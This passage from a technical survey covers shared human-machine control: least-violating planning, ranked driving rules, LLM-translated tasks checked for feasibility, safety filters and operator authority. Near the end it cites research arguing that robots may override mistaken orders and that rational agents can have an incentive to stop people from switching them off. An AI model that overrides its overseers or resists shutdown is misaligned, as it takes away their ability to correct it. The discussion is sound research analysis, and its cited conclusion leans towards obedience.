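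When tasks have deadlines, a planner also needs to compare being late with breaking a rule. Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human in the Loop Least Violating Robot Control Synthesis*, measure both in units of time and add them up:

d_h = h · d_c + (1 − h) · d_d

Here d_c is the total time by which the robot overruns its deadlines, and d_d is the time it spends breaking rules that have no deadline, such as "stay off the wet floor". The weight h lies between 0 and 1. The sum d_h, called the hybrid distance, is 0 if the robot satisfies the whole task.

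Suppose a robot should reach a dock within 6 minutes and stay off a wet floor. The dry route takes 9 minutes. The other takes 6, including 2 on the wet floor.

| Route | d_c | d_d | d_h for h = 0.5 | d_h for h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| wet | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The robot crosses the wet floor if h is above 0.4 and goes round if h is below 0.4.

The two parts of the sum count multiple violations differently. Missing two deadlines by 3 minutes each adds 6 to d_c, but breaking two untimed rules at the same time for 3 minutes adds only 3 to d_d. The measure also isn't weighted by how serious a violation is, so a minute on a damp patch counts as much as a minute in a room where people are sleeping.

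### Searching for the least-violating path

Andersson and Dimarogonas build an automaton whose nodes record the status of every requirement. A requirement with a deadline can be satisfied, violated or still open, and one without a deadline has two possible statuses. The dock task has one of each, so it needs 3 × 2 = 6 nodes. Each node also specifies how fast d_c and d_d grow while the robot is in it. The planner combines this automaton with the map and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the smallest hybrid distance.

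As printed, this search can miss the best path, because it keeps only one route to each product state. Suppose the dry and wet routes meet at a junction 4 minutes before the dock. The dry route gets there at minute 5 with a hybrid distance of 0. The wet route gets there at minute 2 with a distance of 1 (for h = 0.5). The search keeps the dry route because its distance is smaller so far, and discards the wet one. It returns a plan with a distance of 1.5, although the wet route would have finished with 1. To find the best path, the search would have to keep both routes, because the dry route has the smaller distance at the junction but the wet route has more time left.

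The search also ends only when the robot has visited every place in the task, so the robot may make a soft visit late but can't skip it. If someone has locked the dock, the planner finds no plan, even though visiting the dock was only a soft requirement. When hard requirements are added, Ahlberg and Dimarogonas must also assume that the hard task doesn't rule out any of the soft visits.

### Planning again from where the operator has taken the robot

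When an operator steers the robot off its route, the robot's plan becomes outdated. In Ahlberg and Dimarogonas's work on unknown operator tasks, the robot then runs the search again from its current region and from the automaton node that matches what it has done so far. The new search carries over the violations the robot has already accumulated. The choice of route depends on the time already used but not on these violations, because they add the same amount to every remaining route.

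Suppose the dock's deadline is minute 9 instead of 6. The robot sets out on the dry route, which violates nothing. The operator immediately spends 3 minutes taking it to a shelf and back. The dry route would now end 3 minutes late, at a distance of 1.5 for h = 0.5, while the wet route would end on time, at a distance of 1. The new plan therefore crosses the wet floor, and a harmless side trip has led the robot to break one of its own rules.

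In the grid example of Ahlberg and Dimarogonas, the robot's own plan was to reach its last stop at time 11. The deadline for that stop was apparently time 12. (The printed formula attaches this deadline to another region, but the planned routes show that it must belong to the last stop.) On the first run, the operator's detours delayed the robot until time 19, 7 units late. By the fourth run, the robot had estimated enough of the operator's task to plan for both tasks. It reached the same stop at time 13, 1 unit late, and the operator no longer had to steer.

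Both tasks in this example are soft, and only the safety rules are hard. The parameter h weights lateness against breaking untimed rules, but it doesn't rank the two tasks, so a minute's delay to the operator's task carries the same penalty as a minute's delay to the robot's. Favouring the operator or the robot would require a separate weight for each task.

### Orders given during a run

An operator can also state a new task instead of steering. Guo and colleagues allow orders of the form "pick something up at one place, then deliver it to another", written ◇(a ∧ ◇b), with a preferred deadline. The robot keeps its existing plan and looks for two points where it can leave that plan, one for the pick-up and one for the delivery. If the plan has 20 stops left, the robot has 190 pairs to try.

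The planner chooses among these pairs in two stages:

1. It looks for the pair that meets the deadline at the lowest extra cost.
2. If no pair meets the deadline, it minimises the delay plus the extra cost.

In the second office simulation, the robot was patrolling three rooms. At 2,100 seconds, the operator ordered a delivery from r1 to r7, due by 2,700 seconds. The robot fitted the order into its patrol and completed it at 2,400 seconds, so the simulation tested only the first stage.

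The two stages weigh delay very differently. Suppose one pair of stops meets the deadline at an extra cost of 500, and another misses it by 5 seconds at an extra cost of 10. The first stage picks the pair that meets the deadline, and would do so however small the other pair's delay was. If no pair meets the deadline, the second stage treats one second of delay as equal to one unit of cost.

Guo and colleagues state that the robot completes every such order in finite time, but it can't complete an order that conflicts with the hard task. If the hard task forbids room r5, a delivery to r5 has an infinite cost wherever the planner inserts it. The robot should then refuse the order and tell the operator why, but the published algorithm has no step for this.

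### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

If a planner weights its rules, enough of a minor benefit can always justify a major violation. Ranking the rules prevents this, because a lower rule matters only when two plans do equally well on all the higher ones. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) motivates ranking with laws under which a robot may disobey its operator if another human life is in danger. Its planner looks for a path that satisfies as many of the high-priority tasks as possible.

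Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, apply rankings to self-driving cars. ("Lexicographic" means that the planner compares plans as a dictionary orders words, with the first difference deciding.) In their running example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and can pass it only by leaving its lane. The rules, from highest to lowest, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. Each rule has a whole-number cost that shows how badly a trajectory violates it:

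| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| passes but doesn't fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| stays in the lane, making little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined cost is 32 times the collision cost, plus 4 times the progress cost, plus the lane cost. The progress cost is at most 6 and the lane cost at most 3, so together they contribute at most 27 and can never outweigh a collision. The weights encode the ranking, so an ordinary solver can minimise the sum.

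This works only because the costs are whole numbers with an upper limit. Halder and colleagues obtain them by dividing each rule's possible violations into intervals. The intervals also stop tiny differences from deciding the outcome. With exact costs, a plan with costs of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with costs of 3.006 and 2.

Rounding can also reverse the order of two plans. The third trajectory in the table makes slightly more progress than the second, so an exact ranking would prefer it. But both fall into the same progress interval, so the lane rule puts the second one ahead. The result therefore depends on how the intervals are set as well as how the rules are ranked. In 10,000 simple test problems, finer intervals brought the results closer to those of the exact ranking.

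Halder and colleagues also measure violations differently from Andersson and Dimarogonas. Their measure combines how far the car breaks a rule with how long it does so. Distance alone can't distinguish a car that is returning to its lane from one that stays equally far outside. At one simulated intersection, a car using a measure based on time alone drove off the road and stayed there. Unlike the hybrid distance, that measure doesn't add up the time spent in violation, so the result is weak evidence about the hybrid distance.

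The main tests used 12 ranked driving rules. The car's own speed and steering limits came first, avoiding collisions second, making way for an ambulance third, and keeping to the schedule last. In the intersection, the car left its lane to let an ambulance pass, returned, and braked hard when another driver cut in.

On 1,750 recorded or simulated traffic scenarios from a public benchmark, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. Where it found one, the two methods did about equally well. But 0.38 seconds is longer than the car's 0.2-second planning steps.

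The planner doesn't always find the best-ranked trajectory, because it tries random samples and refines the good ones. In about a quarter of the scenarios, an existing planner, Frenetix, found a better-ranked one. So even "don't collide" is only a very high priority in this scheme. Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve each planned violation. If either rejects the plan, the car would carry out a collision-free emergency manoeuvre.

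### Requests in ordinary language

Operators are unlikely to write their requests as formulas. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, let a language model translate them, and check the result before the machine acts on it:

1. The operator describes the task in words, and the language model turns it into signal temporal logic.
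2. A filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and".
3. For each part, the filter computes the set of states from which the machine can satisfy it, and checks that the current state belongs to that set.
4. If every part passes, a planner computes the route. Otherwise, the language model tells the operator which part is impossible and asks for a change.

In the first test, a school bus had to reach three pick-up points within 30 minutes. One of them lay behind a school zone that was closed at that hour, so the task was impossible. Choi and colleagues used three language models from 2024 and 2025 to translate the task and assess whether it was feasible. ChatGPT-4o classified it as feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 classified it as potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three translations.

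In another test, the researchers changed a drone's task so that the drone had to be in two separate areas at once. The filter identified the impossible part of the task. The language model then explained that the areas were far apart and suggested visiting them at different times.

Splitting the formula also speeds up planning. For a 30-second drone flight, it cut planning time from 286 to 41 seconds. But some splits make the task stricter. For example, "don't enter the zone until you have reached the goal" becomes "never enter the zone, and reach the goal at some point". If a second goal lies inside the zone, the planner finds no route for the stricter version, even though the drone could have completed the original task.

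### What the feasibility check misses

The filter checks each part separately, so it can approve parts that are impossible to satisfy together. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave fixing it to future work. The robot facing two lorries had the same problem, which matters especially when tasks conflict. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel within 10 minutes and the operator asks it to inspect a roof in the same period. Each task passes the check even if there isn't time for both. The planner would then fail to find a route, so the robot wouldn't set off, but the operator would get no explanation of the conflict.

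A feasible formula can also differ from what the operator asked for. The translations that Choi and colleagues print contain several such errors:

- The bus had to return to its starting point after the pick-ups. ChatGPT-4o and Claude wrote "be at the start at some time in the first 60 steps", which is already true when the bus sets off.
- The bus could visit the pick-up points in any order. Llama fixed the order, and its nested deadlines allow the last visit as late as step 180 instead of step 60.
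- Construction work was to begin the next day. ChatGPT-4o noted that the bus could cross the site today, but its formula forbids this for the first 26 steps.
- The drone could enter a special zone once it had reached a certain goal. ChatGPT-4o's formula keeps it out of the zone for the whole flight, unless the zone and the goal overlap.

The filter rejected the bus task for another reason, and it correctly approved the drone task as feasible. It cannot detect when a formula misstates the request, because it only checks whether the machine can carry out the formula. The operator could catch some of these errors if the system translated the formula back into plain words and asked for confirmation. Newer models may make fewer of them, but a feasibility check alone would still miss those that remain.

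### Who sets the weights and ranks

In most of these schemes, the designer chooses the initial weight and the operator's steering then changes it, which can have larger effects than the operator intends. In a simulation by Ahlberg and Dimarogonas, the weight h started at 0.5. The operator steered for four control steps, which took the robot into a different region from the one it had planned, and the learning algorithm set h to 1. The robot then met its deadlines, but the time it spent in areas it was supposed to avoid rose from 0.04 to 0.10 time units. With h = 1, the planner gives no weight to that time, even if the operator only wanted deadlines to count for more.

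In Andersson and Dimarogonas's method, the planner shows the operator a path with its d_c and d_d. The operator can approve the path, ask for less lateness or less rule-breaking, or cancel the task. This needs no model of how the operator steers. Tumova and colleagues note that several other methods also use human feedback without modelling the human. The operator can see how much lateness and rule-breaking each choice involves, but has to stop and read the figures, which is hardly practical while driving.

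*Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kamale and Vasile, 2024) lets users specify in advance how a team of robots may relax an impossible mission and the penalty for each relaxation. The planner may use only these relaxations. This suits carefully prepared missions, but it requires users to foresee what might go wrong.

Rankings need less tuning than weights, but someone still has to justify the order. Halder and colleagues rank staying in the lane above giving way at intersections. When the two conflict, their planner enters an intersection ahead of a car with priority rather than straying noticeably further out of its lane, provided it predicts no collision and breaks no other higher-ranked rule. Many drivers would choose differently. The designers also set the scale of each rule's intervals by hand.

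The operator may not be the right person to change a weight permanently. A warehouse manager may want every package inspected, while an operator in a hurry would rather skip one. In Baran and colleagues' software, a separate signal starts a teaching phase, and only the driving recorded in that phase changes β. An operator can therefore skip one inspection without teaching the robot to skip the rest. In their demonstration, the operator could send the signal from the same joystick that steers the robot. But the software accepts the signal from any interface, so a company could reserve it for the manager.

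## How much authority the operator keeps

In the parking lot, the driver chooses the bay and steers freely until a command would rule out parking in either bay. But the driver can't ask for more or less help, and the engineers decided which bays and obstacles to include. An operator can therefore have a lot of authority over the goal and the immediate commands, but none over the degree of assistance or the rules.

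### Who decides what in each scheme

| Scheme | Momentary command | Goal | Degree of assistance | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | the operator adds to the machine's command, with less effect near forbidden regions | the operator can order extra tasks | a distance formula sets it | the designer writes the tasks, and the operator's steering changes only the weight of the soft one |
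| Gao and colleagues | the operator decides, unless the command is forbidden for both bays | the operator picks either bay | the designer | the designer |
| Jiang and colleagues | the controller blends both commands, then filters the result | the operator picks any empty bay | the operator | the planners, before the drive |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues | the machine carries out the operator's command with probability 1 − α | the designer | the designer | the designer |
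| Fu and Topcu | the operator acts when the policy hands over, and the policy picks the action | the designer | the designer | the designer |

None of these schemes lets the operator change a hard rule during the run. In the first three, the operator can keep the machine from ever finishing, which is also a kind of authority over the goal. Deadlines and similar devices remove that authority.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between direct control, which people have when they steer a system or can intervene in what it does, and indirect control, or "control-by-design", which they have through the way it is built. The operator has direct control, but somebody else usually has indirect control, and people seem to mind that. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, a third party's involvement in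 programming or operating the robot reduced the user's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. The sample was small, young and mostly female, but the result suggests that a filter that intervenes less can't fully make up for rules that someone else wrote.

### Measuring authority over commands

The simplest measure is the share of commands that the controller changes. This share depends on the operator as much as on the controller, since a careful operator may never trigger a correction.

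A second measure is the size of the changes, which can rank filters differently from the first measure. In the earlier example of the cart approaching the end of the track, the operator holds a command of 0.7. The sharper barrier filter changes three of the first five commands, by 0.53 on average, while the gentler one changes four, by 0.44 on average. It is unclear which filter leaves the operator with more authority.

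The size of the allowed command set doesn't depend on what the operator asks for. At x = 8.7, the cart's allowed commands are [−0.1, 0.2], which is 27% of the full range. But size gives every command equal weight, including those no operator would want. For example, excluding the other 73% doesn't affect an operator who only wants to creep forward at 0.1.

None of these numbers measures whether people feel in control, so researchers also use questionnaires. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, propose the angle between the operator's command and the executed one as a measure that a robot could compute while it runs. In their experiment with a robot arm, participants tended to report feeling less in control when this angle was large.

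The angle works for their arm because the joystick sets the speed and the assistance changes only the direction. But it would miss much of what a safety filter does. If an operator drives straight at a wall at 0.8 metres per second and the filter reduces the speed to 0.3, the angle is 0.

### A filter with a bound on its restrictiveness

A filter with exact allowed sets overrides the operator only when it must, but exact sets are often too expensive to compute. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, replace them with random trials. At each step, their filter does the following:

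1. It predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to.
2. From there, it draws N random sequences of further commands and simulates each one.
3. If at least one sequence is safe, it passes the proposed command on and stores the safest sequence as a backup.
4. If none is safe, it carries out the next command of the backup it stored earlier.

Every sequence has to end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill, so the filter can always extend its backup. If it finds a safe sequence at the first step, the machine stays safe from then on. An unlucky draw can therefore reduce the operator's freedom but can't cause a collision. The proof assumes an exact model without disturbances.

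The bound on restrictiveness concerns the fourth step. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the sequences the filter might draw are safe. It should then be very unlikely to miss them all. Park and colleagues prove that the chance is at most β if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples, but a direct calculation shows that fewer are enough. If each draw is safe with probability above 0.1, the chance that N independent draws all fail is below 0.9ᴺ, which drops below 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 350.

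The weakness of the bound is that "likely" refers to the filter's own way of drawing sequences. If it mostly tries passing an obstacle on the right, it may overlook an easy way past on the left and still meet the bound. Park and colleagues compared two ways of drawing sequences for a small robot among obstacles. One spreads the samples over several clusters, and the other concentrates them in one. They tested every point of a fine grid, then drew 100,000 more sequences wherever the filter had intervened:

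| Samples drawn from | Grid points with an intervention | Largest share of safe sequences at any of them |
|---|---|---|
| several clusters | 4,672 | 0.39% |
| one cluster | 5,730 | 0.36% |

Both versions are far below the permitted 10%, but the second intervenes at 1,058 more points and, in a test drive, left the robot stuck among the obstacles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee isn't an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

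Another test applied the filter to a learned controller, instead of a person, at a simulated crossroads. With five vehicles, the controller alone caused a collision in 15 of 100 cases. The filter prevented all of these collisions but intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway. The bound also doesn't limit how much the backup command can differ from the one it replaces, which could matter a lot to a human driver.

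### Weak control

All these filters check a command after the operator gives it. In *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, Inoue and Gupta (2018) instead have the controller first offer a set of commands, from which people choose whichever they like for their own reasons. Their examples are power grids and traffic systems, where users' priorities may be private or may differ from the operating company's.

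The controller computes a preferred command v and widens it into a set of allowed commands. In the simplest version, people may deviate from each component of v by up to a fraction γ of its value. Suppose demand on a small grid is 10 megawatts too high and γ is 0.2. The preferred cut is 10 megawatts, but households may choose any cut from 8 to 12, which leaves an imbalance of at most 2 megawatts.

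The controller reacts to people's choices and people react to the controller, so the swings can grow. Inoue and Gupta prevent this by subtracting the predicted effect of the chosen command from the measured output. This leaves only the outside disturbance, so people's choices no longer feed back into the next request. They prove that the whole system is stable for every sequence of choices if the plant and the controller are each stable and the controller's model of the plant is exact.

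Giving the operator more freedom reduces performance, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to γ. A designer can decide how much loss is acceptable and choose the largest γ that keeps the loss within that limit. The controller can also learn which deviations people prefer and reshape the set to suit those preferences within the same limit.

However, the size of the set is a fixed fraction of v, so the operator has the most freedom when the disturbance is large and only one possible command when nothing is wrong. A safety filter instead leaves the operator free when danger is far away. Stability is also a weaker guarantee than a temporal-logic specification, because a stable system can still hit an obstacle. And the proof assumes that people always choose from the set, whereas a guiding controller has to handle a driver who doesn't.

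### Letting the operator set the share

In Jiang and colleagues' remote parking system, the operator uses the same wheel and pedals to drive and to set α, the automation's share of control. The filter then checks the blend of the operator's and the automation's commands.

When the blend is forbidden, the filter searches for the allowed command closest to the operator's command, not the blend. If the operator's command is safe for the bay the controller infers the operator wants, it goes through unchanged. This sensibly handles the case where two safe commands have an unsafe average, but it works only for the inferred bay, because the printed formula divides 0 by 0 for any other bay.

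Setting α high also hands over the choice of goal, since the automation heads for the bay it can reach soonest.

Jiang and colleagues tried the system with two people, who parked a one-tenth-scale car from a control room over a 5G link. Both had driving licences, and one had used the system before. Each drove with and without the automation, and both parked safely every time. They gave the automation a larger share of control in the middle and at the end of the manoeuvre. The newcomer rated their feeling of control at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the experienced user rated it at 6.

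These ratings show very little. Two people can't represent remote drivers in general, and one of them already knew the system. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate ratings for the drives with and without automation, or any for driving without the filter, so there is nothing to compare the 5 and the 6 with. They call their results preliminary.

Collier and colleagues tested a similar control with 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The automation steered straight for the object, and the arm moved only while the person used the joystick. In the first part, the researchers set α without revealing it. Participants could usually distinguish settings that differed by at least 0.2. They felt less in control as α increased. They also felt more in control on longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52.

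In the second part, participants could adjust α with a dial, which started at 0.5 in every trial. The average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials and was near 1 in about a fifth. Participants left the dial alone during two thirds of the trials, perhaps because steering and adjusting at once takes too much attention. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced participants. If so, the designer who chooses the default keeps much of the authority that the dial was meant to give the operator.

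Letting users choose is an older idea. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had users of an assistive arm tune how it shared control. According to Collier and colleagues, those users chose settings that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying it. Collier and colleagues also describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full automation took less effort but participants gave manual control the higher average satisfaction rating. An engineer who optimises only speed or effort may therefore take away something users value.

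### A gentler filter for racing drivers

In the largest of these user studies, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people raced a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit. The simulator's equations of motion weren't available, so the researchers spent more than three weeks training a neural network to estimate two quantities, V and Q. V is the smallest clearance the car would have from the track edge and the other car under the best possible driving from that point on. Q is the same clearance if the driver first gives a particular command.

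They compared two filters that use the same network:

- The last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero, then substitutes the command that the network considers safest.
- The human-centered filter looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies Q ≥ 0.7V, so the clearance can shrink by at most 30% per step.

The second is a barrier filter of the kind described earlier. In practice, it searches only 2,000 points on the line between the driver's command and the one the network rates safest, because a wider search relied too heavily on the network's imperfect estimates and led to more failures. The car would provably stay safe if the values of Q and V were exact, but they are learned, so its safety has to be measured.

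Each filter group had 29 people and a group without assistance had 25, and the groups had similar driving experience. Everyone drove for 5 minutes unaided, then for 10 minutes with their group's filter or none, then for 5 minutes unaided again. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants that they might get help, which controlled for the effect of expecting it. Arrows on the screen showed each correction.

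The human-centered filter brought failures close to zero. Compared with the unaided group, it significantly reduced how often cars left the track and the overall failure rate, but the drop in collisions wasn't significant. The human-centered filter also had fewer failures than the last-resort filter, though that difference could be due to chance.

The measures of authority gave a mixed picture:

| Measure | Human-centered filter | Last-resort filter |
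|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The human-centered filter stepped in more often but changed the input less. How much less depends on whether the averages include the time without interventions, which Oh and colleagues leave unclear. If the averages include that time, as the plots do, a typical correction was about 0.61 for the human-centered filter and 1.55 for the other. If they cover only the interventions, the total change over the session was almost the same for both filters.

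Drivers with the human-centered filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and found the drive smoother. They were also more satisfied than either that group or the drivers without assistance. The unassisted drivers felt most in control, though not significantly more than the human-centered group.

Oh and colleagues' conclusion that their filter doesn't compromise agency is too strong, because a study with groups of this size could easily miss a moderate loss. The comparison between the filters is more convincing, but one filter both acts earlier and stays close to the driver's command, so the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a filter that waited until the last moment and then made the smallest possible change would have separated them.

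The researchers tested such a filter with an automated driver, along with nine others that acted progressively earlier. Acting earlier made the drive smoother but increased the average change to the driver's input. Staying close to the driver's command may therefore explain much of the increase in drivers' sense of control, while acting early may mainly add comfort.

### Steering a robot arm in virtual reality

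In the study of BarrierIK by Guler and colleagues, ten people used three solvers, each with and without blending. One solver had no obstacle avoidance, one added a penalty for coming close to obstacles, and one used the barrier condition. In each trial, participants had three minutes to put three cubes into a basket in a cluttered scene, with at most five collisions. They did five trials with each of the six set-ups, in random order.

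Most set-ups succeeded in about 80% of trials. Blending with the penalty did worse on average and varied more. The combined score for workload, control, assistance and safety ratings was highest for blending with the barrier condition, followed by the set-up with no help. No two set-ups differed significantly on this score.

The average ranking hides a split among participants. Some preferred blending with the barrier condition, and others preferred no help at all. The set-ups in between were less popular, and participants reported less control when the assistance departed from what they intended. They also rated the unaided set-up fairly high for safety, although it did nothing to avoid obstacles, perhaps because a predictable arm feels safe even when it isn't. These results are hints at most, but they suggest that a single default may not suit everyone.

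### Signs of over-reliance

A driver who trusts the filter may brake later or stop practising. The racing study was designed to detect the second effect by having everyone drive the final session without a filter. Drivers who never had a filter got faster each session. Both filter groups were fastest in the middle session, then slowed down in the final one, where they were slightly slower than the drivers who had never had a filter.

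Oh and colleagues interpret this as a possible tendency towards over-reliance, but the differences weren't significant. Drivers can be expected to slow down somewhat when they lose assistance. The comparison between groups in the last session is more informative, and that gap was small. Lap time is also an indirect measure of dependence on the filter, and more crashes in the last session would have been stronger evidence.

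Ten minutes with a filter is too short to show how months of use would change an operator's behaviour. The two remote drivers in Jiang and colleagues' study did change their behaviour by handing parts of the manoeuvre to the automation, but the automation was meant for that. Long-term changes matter most for guarantees based on a model of the operator, such as those of Cubuktepe and colleagues. A filter whose guarantee holds for every possible command stays safe with a careless driver, though it may have to intervene more and more often.

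### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners have limited pilots' control authority for decades. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners such as the A320 have hard limits. While the flight controls work normally, the pilot can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or exceed a load of 2.5 g with the flaps up, however far the stick moves. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Beyond a bank of about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

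A hard limit lets a pilot pull the controls as hard as possible in an emergency without overstressing the aircraft. A pilot can exceed a soft limit with deliberate effort, which may be necessary in an emergency the designers didn't foresee. The effort required also gives the pilot a chance to notice a mistake before exceeding the limit.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters intervenes much less often. It compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its developers' first requirement was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then avoiding collisions. It therefore waits until the last moment, like the last-resort filter in the racing study, and the pilot can override it.

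*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) distinguishes systems that need a person's approval for every action from those that act independently under a person's supervision, and recommends the second kind where human decisions may be too slow. A pull-up clearly calls for the second kind, especially if the pilot has lost consciousness. Including an override does no harm in that case, because an unconscious pilot won't use it.

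### Who should have the last word

The case for overriding people is that they make mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) state this mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer what the person wants from the orders. An obedient robot carries out each order, while the alternative is to do whatever seems best given all the orders so far.

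Suppose a wheelchair user always wants door A but selects door B by mistake 20% of the time. After nine orders for A and one for B, the odds that the user wants A are 4⁸, or about 65,000, to 1. A wheelchair that infers the user's goal from these orders goes to A, while one that obeys each order goes to the wrong door whenever the user selects B.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, a robot that infers what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys orders. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the greater the eventual benefit of inference, but the longer the robot takes to learn what the person wants.

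The main argument for obedience is that the robot's model of the user may be wrong. The example assumes that the user's wish never changes, so the wheelchair would ignore the tenth order even if the user had really changed their mind. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that didn't know about some of the things the person cared about. These robots obeyed too rarely, because they treated orders that made sense only in light of those things as mistakes, and they could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered more things than the person cared about obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

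This suggests a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders remain unexplained, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when the model lacked relevant considerations and did no harm otherwise. But no order in these simulations affected what happened later. A real car can hit a wall on the first order, so a trial period of complete obedience would need a safety filter.

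Obedience also matters because people need to be able to stop a machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that many ways of designing a rational agent give it a strong incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

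The guiding controllers override the operator for a different reason. They enforce a rule regardless of what the operator wants. But the rule is somebody's model of what people want, and it can also be incomplete. For example, the parking specification forbids leaving the lot. If a fire breaks out there, the driver has good reason to leave, but the controller will treat every attempt as an error because, like the robots with missing considerations, it can't represent that reason. The finding about extra considerations suggests that giving the controller more possible goals than seem necessary, including an emergency exit, would partly solve this.

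An override button would let the operator handle cases that nobody thought of, but the specification would then be guaranteed to hold only for operators who don't press it. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who would get hurt. Milli and colleagues want a self-driving car to give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches to manual driving by accident. A soft limit that takes deliberate effort to exceed would stop many accidental commands, but not a determined person with bad judgement. For a rule that protects bystanders, a hard limit is easier to defend if the engineers are confident that the rule has no sensible exceptions.

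## What the guarantee assumes and how it fails

The safety theorems behind these filters share one form. The machine obeys its safety rule, whatever the operator commands, if four conditions hold:

1. The machine moves as the model predicts, and every disturbance stays within the assumed bounds.
2. The controller knows the machine's state, at least to within a stated error.
3. The controller finds an allowed command and sends it in time.
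4. The run starts in a state from which the rule is achievable.

If any of the theorem's conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the machine is safe. The formula must also express what people want, and the proof can't establish that it does. Guarantees based on a statistical model of the operator hold only if that model is also correct, but a wrong guess about the operator's goal doesn't invalidate the safety theorem.

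### A push stronger than the bound

At x = 8.7, the filter reduces the operator's command from 0.7 to 0.2, which moves the cart to 8.9 and leaves just enough room for the strongest assumed gust, 0.1. A gust of 0.3 would instead push the cart to 9.2, off the end of the track. The same gust in the middle of the track would leave the cart safely on it.

Assuming gusts of up to 0.3 from the start would not solve the problem, because it leaves this cart with no safe state. Full reverse is only −0.1, so a steady push of 0.3 moves the cart forward by at least 0.2 per step. The recursion for the invariant set shrinks bay B from [8, 9] to [8, 8.8], [8, 8.6] and [8, 8.4], and then to nothing. Any bound above 0.1 has the same effect, even on the whole track. A wider margin therefore requires a stronger reverse gear. If the cart could reverse at 0.3, the bay would be safe again, and the limit at 8.7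 would drop from 0.2 to 0.

A weaker assumption requires less. If at most one push of 0.3 can occur per run, keeping x + u at or below 8.7 is enough. Ordinary gusts then take the cart no further than 8.8, and the big push takes it no further than 9. Full reverse holds it there, but a second big push would break the rule.

Another option is to estimate the disturbance during the run. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) does this and computes how far off the estimate can be. If the estimate and its error bound showed that the wind was pushing the cart backwards by at least 0.06, the limit at 8.7 would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. But the bound assumes that the disturbance changes no faster than a set rate, so a sudden shove can still push the error past it. A faster estimator reduces the error caused by changing disturbances, but not the error caused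 by a wrong model.

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) addresses the case where the model of the machine is wrong. The filter keeps a reference model safe while an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow that model. The machine and the reference model differ while the controller is still adapting, so the filter's safety margin has to include a bound on that difference.

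### Noisy readings

If the cart's position reading can be off by 0.05, the filter has to use the worst position within that error, and the limit at a reading of 8.7 drops from 0.2 to 0.15. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a result of this kind for machines with limited commands. It shrinks the safe set so that whenever the estimated state is in the smaller set, the true state is in the original one.

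Ignoring the error can make a filter nearly useless. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a car that locates itself by a beacon and can't measure its heading. The readings get worse as it drives away from the beacon, towards a goal behind an obstacle. They compared filters over 2,000 runs each:

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Time steps with an intervention | Mean clearance |
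|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.4% | none | 0.00 m |
| treats the estimate as exact | 61.3% | 19% | 0.04 m |
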